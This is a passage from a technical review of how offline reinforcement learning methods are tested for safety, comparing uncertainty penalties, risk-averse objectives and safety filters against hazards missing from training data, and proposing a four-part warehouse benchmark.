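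MOPO may have failed here for reasons unrelated to the speed limit, since the dataset has only 18 episodes and MOPO also did badly on the fusion, pipeline and rocket tasks. The benchmark combines ordinary reward and penalties in one score, so a slow robot could score the same as a fast one with a few penalties, and Gao and colleagues don't report how often each policy broke the limit. Lack of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the fusion dataset is even smaller and seven of the nine methods beat the recorded behaviour there.

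It's also unclear whether breaking the limit ends the episode. The paper's main text describes both an ending and a large negative score, while the appendix describes only the penalty. RAMBO's score fits the appendix better, because it is more than four times as far below the random policy's score as the expert's is above it. A single penalty of 100 could hardly have that effect when an expert can earn about 3,000 points over 1,000 steps. If the episode does continue, the robot can recover by slowing down, so the violation is more like those in DSRL than a fatal crash.

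The insulin task has a more obvious hazard. The simulation ends if the patient's blood glucose falls below 40 or reaches 600, and the effects of a dose are delayed. Behaviour cloning and TD3+BC, which both stay close to the logged actions, roughly matched the recorded behaviour, while the other methods scored less than half as much. Again, the total score doesn't show how many simulated patients reached a dangerous level.

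### Adding rare penalties to D4RL

*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) instead adds hazards to D4RL's robots, following a design by Urpí and colleagues (2021). HalfCheetah sometimes receives a large penalty for running too fast, and Hopper and Walker2d sometimes receive one for leaning too far. An episode also ends early if the robot's body leaves a healthy range.

Fukazawa and colleagues report the average return and also the average of the worst tenth of episodes, which D4RL's usual score leaves out. On Hopper's medium-expert data, for example, FQL, which maximises average return, averaged 341 points per episode but −9 in its worst tenth. The new method, RADAC, averaged 1,278 overall and 801 in its worst tenth. RADAC estimates the whole distribution of returns and trains the policy to improve the worst outcomes while staying close to the logged actions. It had the best result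 on both measures for all six datasets.

The penalties are random, but they follow the same rule in training and testing. Suppose running fast earns 10 points per step with a 5% chance of losing 70, while running slowly earns a steady 5. Running fast earns more on average (10 − 0.05 × 70 = 6.5 points), but its worst outcomes are much worse. A dataset with 100,000 fast steps would contain about 5,000 penalties, enough to estimate the risk well. The test measures whether a method will give up some average reward to avoid a risk it can estimate. This ability is valuable for safety, but it is different from caution about a danger that does not appear in the data.

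Reporting the worst tenth of episodes also has limits, because a test with few episodes can miss rare failures. Fukazawa and colleagues use 50 episodes, so the worst tenth is only five. A policy that fails catastrophically in one of every 1,000 episodes on average has about a 95% chance of completing all 50 without such a failure.

### Medical records

Medical records document real, irreversible harm. They lack a simulator in which to test a new policy, and it would be unethical to try one on patients to measure how many die. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) tests the same method on D4RL and on intensive-care records of sepsis patients, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared directly.

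Geo-IQL extends IQL by subtracting a penalty from the reward of logged steps that have few close neighbours in the data. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, it raised the score from 80.1 to 98.9, and in the simulator, the robot hopped further or for longer. For sepsis, the policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Wanjari couldn't run this policy on patients, so instead compares it with what clinicians did.

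| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with clinicians, final steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Estimated advantage over clinicians' choices | −0.017 | 0.014 |
| Deviation in blood-pressure drug doses | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Deviation in fluid doses | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Agreement on extreme treatments | 98.4% | 97.9% |

Wanjari interprets the results as active improvement on the clinicians within safety constraints. But the estimated advantage comes from Q-values learned from the same records, so errors in those values could make it wrong too. Geo-IQL does slightly worse than IQL on the last three rows, which Wanjari classes as safety measures. That doesn't prove Geo-IQL is more dangerous, since a policy can only improve on clinicians by sometimes disagreeing with them.

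Agreement in the final steps is also hard to interpret. If the patient recovered, it may mean that the policy has learned a successful treatment. Wanjari takes agreement before a death as a sign that the policy recognises a medical crisis. But if the patient was already in a dead end, as Fatemi and colleagues define it, the last doses could not have changed the outcome, and the policy's recommendations a day or two earlier would matter far more.

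Ideally, one would count how many patients survived among those whose doctors did exactly what the policy recommends, but there are usually too few such patients. With 64.2% agreement at each step, and assuming for simplicity that the steps are independent, the chance of a complete match over 10 decisions is 0.642¹⁰, or about 1.2%. That leaves about 120 out of 10,000 patients, and they may have been more or less ill than the rest at the start.

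## Tests that keep the hazard out of the training data

Researchers test a policy against a held-out hazard, such as the stairwell missing from the warehouse logs, by training it on the offline dataset, running it near the hazard and counting how often the policy enters it. The dataset contains no accidents, so the policy can't do well by learning from them.

### A zone the car has never entered

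Seo and colleagues ran the clearest test of this kind. They used a simulated car, and their model predicted that it would jump to safety whenever it drove into unfamiliar territory. The car moves at a constant 1 metre per second and can only turn left, turn right or go straight. It fails if it strays more than 0.6 metres from the centre line, which never happens in the 1,000 training trajectories.

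Their method is a *safety filter*, which is separate from the policy that does the task. At each step, the filter predicts where the policy's action would lead, and either allows the action or replaces it with a safer one. The researchers build the filter in four steps:

1. They train a world model, which is a dynamics model that works on compressed camera images.
2. They train ten more networks to predict the world model's next state, and measure how much the predictions disagree.
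3. They set a threshold using 500 further safe trajectories. For each trajectory, they find the level that 95% of its steps stay below, and then choose a threshold that is high enough for 95% of the trajectories.
4. They count any predicted step above the threshold as a failure, and train a value function to recognise states from which failure is unavoidable.

Leaving out a discount used in training, the value function is

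V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′)},

where ℓ is negative in a failure and positive elsewhere. Suppose ℓ is 0.4 now. If turning left leads to a V of 0.2 and the other two actions lead to −1, then V is 0.2, because the car still has a way out. If all three lead to −1, V is −1 even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The formula contains no reward, so a tempting shortcut can't outweigh the uncertainty, as it can in MOPO.

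Because the car's true dynamics are simple, the researchers could calculate exactly which states were unsafe and check the filter against them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states that the filter labels safe and the share of unsafe states that it labels unsafe. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how many drives from random safe starting points avoided the zone.

| Uncertainty measure | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy | Safe drives |
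|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, with predicted noise subtracted | 93% | 95% | 0.94 | 97% |
| Spread of the average predictions | 88% | 97% | 0.93 | 94% |
| Rarity of the state and action in the data | 98% | 87% | 0.92 | 77% |
| Largest predicted variance, much like MOPO's u | 78% | 88% | 0.83 | 79% |
| Rarity of the state alone | 99% | 56% | 0.77 | 64% |

The car failed in 21% of drives with an estimate like MOPO's, compared with 3% with the best measure. Judging only the predicted state worked worst, probably because the model wrongly predicted that the car would return to a familiar place. Measures that classified states more accurately did not always keep the car safer. The third measure in the table scored 0.92 but kept the car safe less often than the MOPO-like measure, which scored 0.83.

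The result was also sensitive to the threshold. When Seo and colleagues loosened it by 0.3, the filter detected 43% of unsafe states, down from 95%, and balanced accuracy fell to 0.71. Tightening it by the same amount reduced balanced accuracy only to 0.90.

This is good evidence that an uncertainty estimate can protect an agent from a hazard it has never seen. But in this test the unfamiliar region is also the dangerous one, so a filter that avoids everything unfamiliar does very well. In another version, the car had to avoid a round obstacle in the middle, and the area beyond the edge of the picture was unfamiliar but harmless. Because the uncertainty rule would have penalised the car for escaping, the researchers used the car's true position to switch the rule off, but a robot in an unfamiliar building wouldn't have that help.

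The researchers also used the round obstacle to test how much a few recorded accidents matter. They combined 1,000 careful trajectories with varying numbers of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. With no random trajectories, a filter that relied only on failure labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, while the uncertainty-aware filter had 0.84. Ten random trajectories, which made failures 0.4% of the data, raised these figures to 0.79 and 0.93. With 500, both filters reached 0.97. A held-out test therefore has to exclude the hazard from the training data completely, because a learner can get much of the information it needs from even a handful of accidents.

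The results also depend on where the test drives start. With 50 random trajectories in the data, the label-only filter kept the car safe for 98% of about 10,000 starting points, and the uncertainty-aware filter for 97%. Of the 181 starting points where the car faced the obstacle, the label-only filter kept it safe for 63% and the uncertainty-aware filter for 82%. The uncertainty-aware filter's benefit does not show in the overall average because most starts posed little danger.

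### Penalising uncertainty or forbidding it

Seo and colleagues also tested a robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The 3,000 recorded attempts include failures, so most of this experiment isn't a held-out test. The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 attempts with different filters supervising the same policy.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
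|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Pessimistic values, as in COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Pessimistic values, as in CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Failure labels only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Labels and spread of average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Labels and disagreement (the full method) | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter trained only on successes comes closest to a held-out test, because its training data contained no falling blocks. It cut failures from 41% to 28%. In a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction, it cut them only from 52% to 46%, while the full method cut them to 22%. Uncertainty alone gave much less protection here than in the car test.

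COMBO's pessimism didn't reduce failures. The researchers explain that lowering all the values blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which a filter needs to place accurately. They tried to correct for this by choosing a new cut-off from separate data.

An appendix tests an uncertainty-penalised policy. The researchers trained LOMPO, a relative of MOPO for camera images, with λ = 0.5 and their own disagreement measure as u. They then applied their filter, built from the same dataset, to the same policy. In the normal setting, failures fell from 63% to 26% and successes rose from 36% to 41%, but 33% of attempts were left unfinished. In the hard setting, failures fell from 95% to 36% and successes rose from 5% to 41%, but 23% were left unfinished. Without any penalty, the policy learned nothing useful, mainly because its value estimates were too high. These results fit the finding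 by Sims and colleagues that a penalty can be essential for stable training even if it doesn't detect danger well.

The experiment shows that a policy with an uncertainty penalty can still fail most of the time, even when the measure of uncertainty is good. It is weaker evidence that penalties in general are inferior to filters, because the appendix reports only one value of λ and the filter learned from explicit failure labels as well as uncertainty. Lack of skill probably also explains part of the result, since even a policy trained online failed in 41% of normal attempts.

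The filter also worked on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where most of the ways a tower can fall were missing from the data. The researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. It fell in 8% of replays with the uncertainty-aware filter and 82% with the label-only one. A later paper by other researchers, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), uses the same uncertainty rule when training its own safety filter.

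### Deleting accidents from existing data

Researchers can hold out a hazard by filtering an existing dataset. DSRL includes a filter that deletes every episode whose total reward and total cost fall within chosen ranges. Liu and colleagues used it to create "tempting" datasets by removing high-reward episodes from the low-cost half of the data. In Bullet Safety Gym, policies trained on these datasets usually earned more reward and committed more violations. Deleting every episode with a cost above 0 would remove all violations from the data but leave all the hazards in the simulator.

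This filter can't remove everything a held-out test should remove. It selects episodes by their totals rather than by location, so it keeps an episode in which the robot passes a centimetre from an obstacle. The training data may therefore cover the area around the hazard well. In many Safety Gymnasium tasks, the layout changes from one episode to the next, so there is no fixed region to delete. MetaDrive adds all its costs together, so the filter can't remove collisions while keeping speeding.

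Deleting hazardous episodes can also remove examples of useful skills. If reckless episodes contain the only examples of sharp turns, a policy trained without them may crash because it can't turn sharply. Researchers could check for this by deleting the same number of harmless episodes instead and comparing the results.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed all the unsafe data from 17 of DSRL's Safety Gymnasium tasks. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode. FISOR, which met the same limit on every Safety Gymnasium task that Keswani and colleagues used, passed none of the 17. Of two other recent methods that learn from cost labels, LSPC passed two tasks and CAPS passed one. Behaviour cloning passed none, with an average cost of about 44.

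A method that is excellent at avoiding labelled hazards can be nearly useless when the labelled examples are removed, although the two sets of tasks compared here only partly overlap. With no violations in the data, FISOR treats every state as safe and concentrates on reward. Xue and colleagues point out that these states include those just before an accident that staff stepped in to prevent.

The proposed remedy starts with a description of the danger in words, which a language model turns into code that labels states as unsafe, with a margin for error. A dynamics model then generates rollouts, some of which end in states that the code labels unsafe, and the learner works backwards from these to find the states where a violation can no longer be avoided. With this addition, FISOR passed 15 of the 17 tasks. But its average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and on two of the tasks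 it passed, its reward was about as low as in the worst recorded episode.

This approach suits an engineer who can describe the hazard but has no examples of it, although the researchers did keep 100 unsafe examples per task to check the language model's code. It doesn't test caution about a hazard that nobody has described. The researchers didn't test MOPO or MOReL, so it's unclear how well an uncertainty penalty would work on these datasets.

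### Unseen dangers in familiar places

A robot's logs may include thousands of visits to a place without showing that it is dangerous. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a short corridor beside lava, where a changing wind sometimes blows the agent into the lava. The learner can't see the wind, but the expert who produced the data could and waited when it was unfavourable, so moving forward almost always leads to the goal in the logs.

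A standard method trained on these logs took the corridor and reached the goal in 51% of tests. The new method assumes that moving forward could have ended badly whenever the expert might have waited. It always took a longer, safe route and succeeded in 92% of tests. In another maze, the short route crossed three patches of swamp, each of which had a 30% chance of trapping the agent. The chance of crossing all three blindly is 0.7³, or about 34%, close to the 35% success rate of three of the four standard methods. The new method took the detour and always succeeded.

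The new method also learns from recordings of non-expert behaviour, which include states such as the lava, so these aren't pure held-out tests. In a third maze, with falling rocks, Huang and colleagues also trained the method on forced crossings that ended in collisions. But the corridor is a hard case for MOPO or MOReL, because the data cover it well and contain only good outcomes, so the models would all predict that it is safe.

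Cao and Bansal (2026) show such agreement in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 50% faster. The disagreement measure of Seo and colleagues stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks all predicted the car's usual speed because it was in a familiar position.

Cao and Bansal propose comparing each prediction with what happens next and becoming more cautious after an error. In their example, the filter detected the extra speed and steered away in time. This works if the first error does no serious harm, but at the stairwell the first error would already mean a fall.

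A world model that uses camera images can also compress a safe state and an unsafe one into the same internal representation, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out. A filter that receives only this representation has to treat the two states alike, even if the original images showed the difference.

### A proposed four-part test

Each study above covers part of what a test of uncertainty penalties needs. The design below is a proposal for combining those parts, not an existing benchmark. It classifies each region by whether the logs cover it and whether it is hazardous.

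| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in the logs | An ordinary aisle, which the robot should use | A loading dock where the logs show falls and large losses of reward, which it should avoid |
| Unseen | A corridor with a solid floor, where refusing to enter wastes deliveries | A corridor with an open stairwell, where entering causes a fall |

All four locations are necessary. Without the unseen harmless corridor, a robot could pass the test by avoiding everything new. The loading dock shows whether it can learn from recorded accidents, and the ordinary aisle shows whether it can do the job at all.

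The designers would generate many warehouses and choose at random which corridor to leave out of each one's logs. After training, they would test every policy in two copies of its warehouse, identical except that the unseen corridor has a solid floor in one and a stairwell in the other. Random placement matters because a network might happen to avoid, say, the north side of every building, which would look like caution if the stairwell were always there.

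Tests should also vary how much reward the agent can gain by acting unsafely. In the earlier warehouse example, any λ above 6 kept the robot off a shortcut that gained 3 points, but if the shortcut gained 10, λ would have to exceed 20. A test with only small gains would make a weak penalty look sufficient.

The training code must not include a termination rule or cost label for the stairwell, since either would reveal it. Researchers also shouldn't choose λ by running policies in the test warehouses. They could tune on a separate set of buildings with different hazards, use a fixed number of trial runs, and report how many falls occurred during tuning. Or they could set a threshold from safe data alone, as Seo and colleagues did.

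Each method needs at least two comparisons: one with the same method at λ = 0, which shows what the penalty adds, and one with a method like RAVL, which stabilises the value estimates without measuring the model's uncertainty. If a robot trained with RAVL fell no more often than one trained with MOPO, there would be little reason to think MOPO's penalty was detecting danger.

The results should include four figures, reported separately for each of the four kinds of region where possible:

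- the share of episodes in which the robot enters a hazardous state;
- the average return in the worst 1% of episodes;
- the share of deliveries completed;
- the average return.

The average return can't replace the other measures, because rare falls barely change it. The test also needs enough episodes to detect rare falls. A policy that falls in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a fall, so 300 episodes without a fall are reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Some episodes should start close to the hazard and be reported separately, because an average that includes many easy starts can hide most of the difference between methods.

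### Can a learner pass such a test?

One objection to these tests is that no learner can identify a hazard it has never seen. The two warehouses described earlier produce identical logs, so the robot learns the same policy from either, and it would be unfair to expect it to enter one corridor and avoid the other.

That is correct, but methods can still differ in how often they enter unfamiliar corridors and in what they give up by avoiding them. Suppose a robot has 100 deliveries to make. It can complete 60 by familiar routes, but the other 40 require unfamiliar corridors, four of which have a stairwell.

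| Policy | Deliveries completed | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every unfamiliar corridor | 60 | 0 |
| Enters half of them at random | 78 | 2 |
| Enters all of them | 96 | 4 |
| Enters only the safe ones | 96 | 0 |

The first three policies lie on a straight line, along which each avoided fall means nine fewer deliveries. If the stairwells are placed at random and the data contain no information about where they are, every method should land on this line on average, whatever its λ. A higher λ only moves the method along the line, towards fewer falls and fewer deliveries.

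A method needs information about danger to beat the line. The designers could provide some in a second version of the test, for example by putting railings beside every drop, including the loading dock that appears in the logs. A method that beats the line with railings but only matches it without them has learned something general about drops. If a method beats the line without any clues, the designers should look for a leak in the data or the code.

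The other objection is that the test rewards robots for refusing everything unfamiliar. This is a real risk if the score counts only failures. When Cao and Bansal changed the conditions in a simulated task with a robot arm, Seo and colleagues' filter had the lowest failure rate, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

Reporting completed deliveries shows how many are lost through refusal, but not how much refusal is right. If each delivery earns 10 points and each fall loses 100, entering all the unfamiliar corridors gains 360 points and loses 400, so refusing scores better. If each delivery earns 20, entering gains 720 points and scores better. The proportion of dangerous corridors matters as much as the rewards, and the designers choose it. They should therefore publish results for the harmless and hazardous corridors separately, so that readers can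 apply the proportion they expect in their own buildings. If a fall could kill somebody, readers may not accept any number of extra deliveries in exchange for one.

Cao and Bansal argue that unfinished tasks are less serious than failures because they leave the system intact and able to continue. That is usually true of a robot arm. Seo and colleagues similarly propose that a robot halt and ask for human help when even its fallback action is too uncertain. The test should count these requests separately from other unfinished deliveries, because a person can often solve the problem quickly. It should also record where the robot stops, because halting in a forklift's path could put the robot in a hazardous state.
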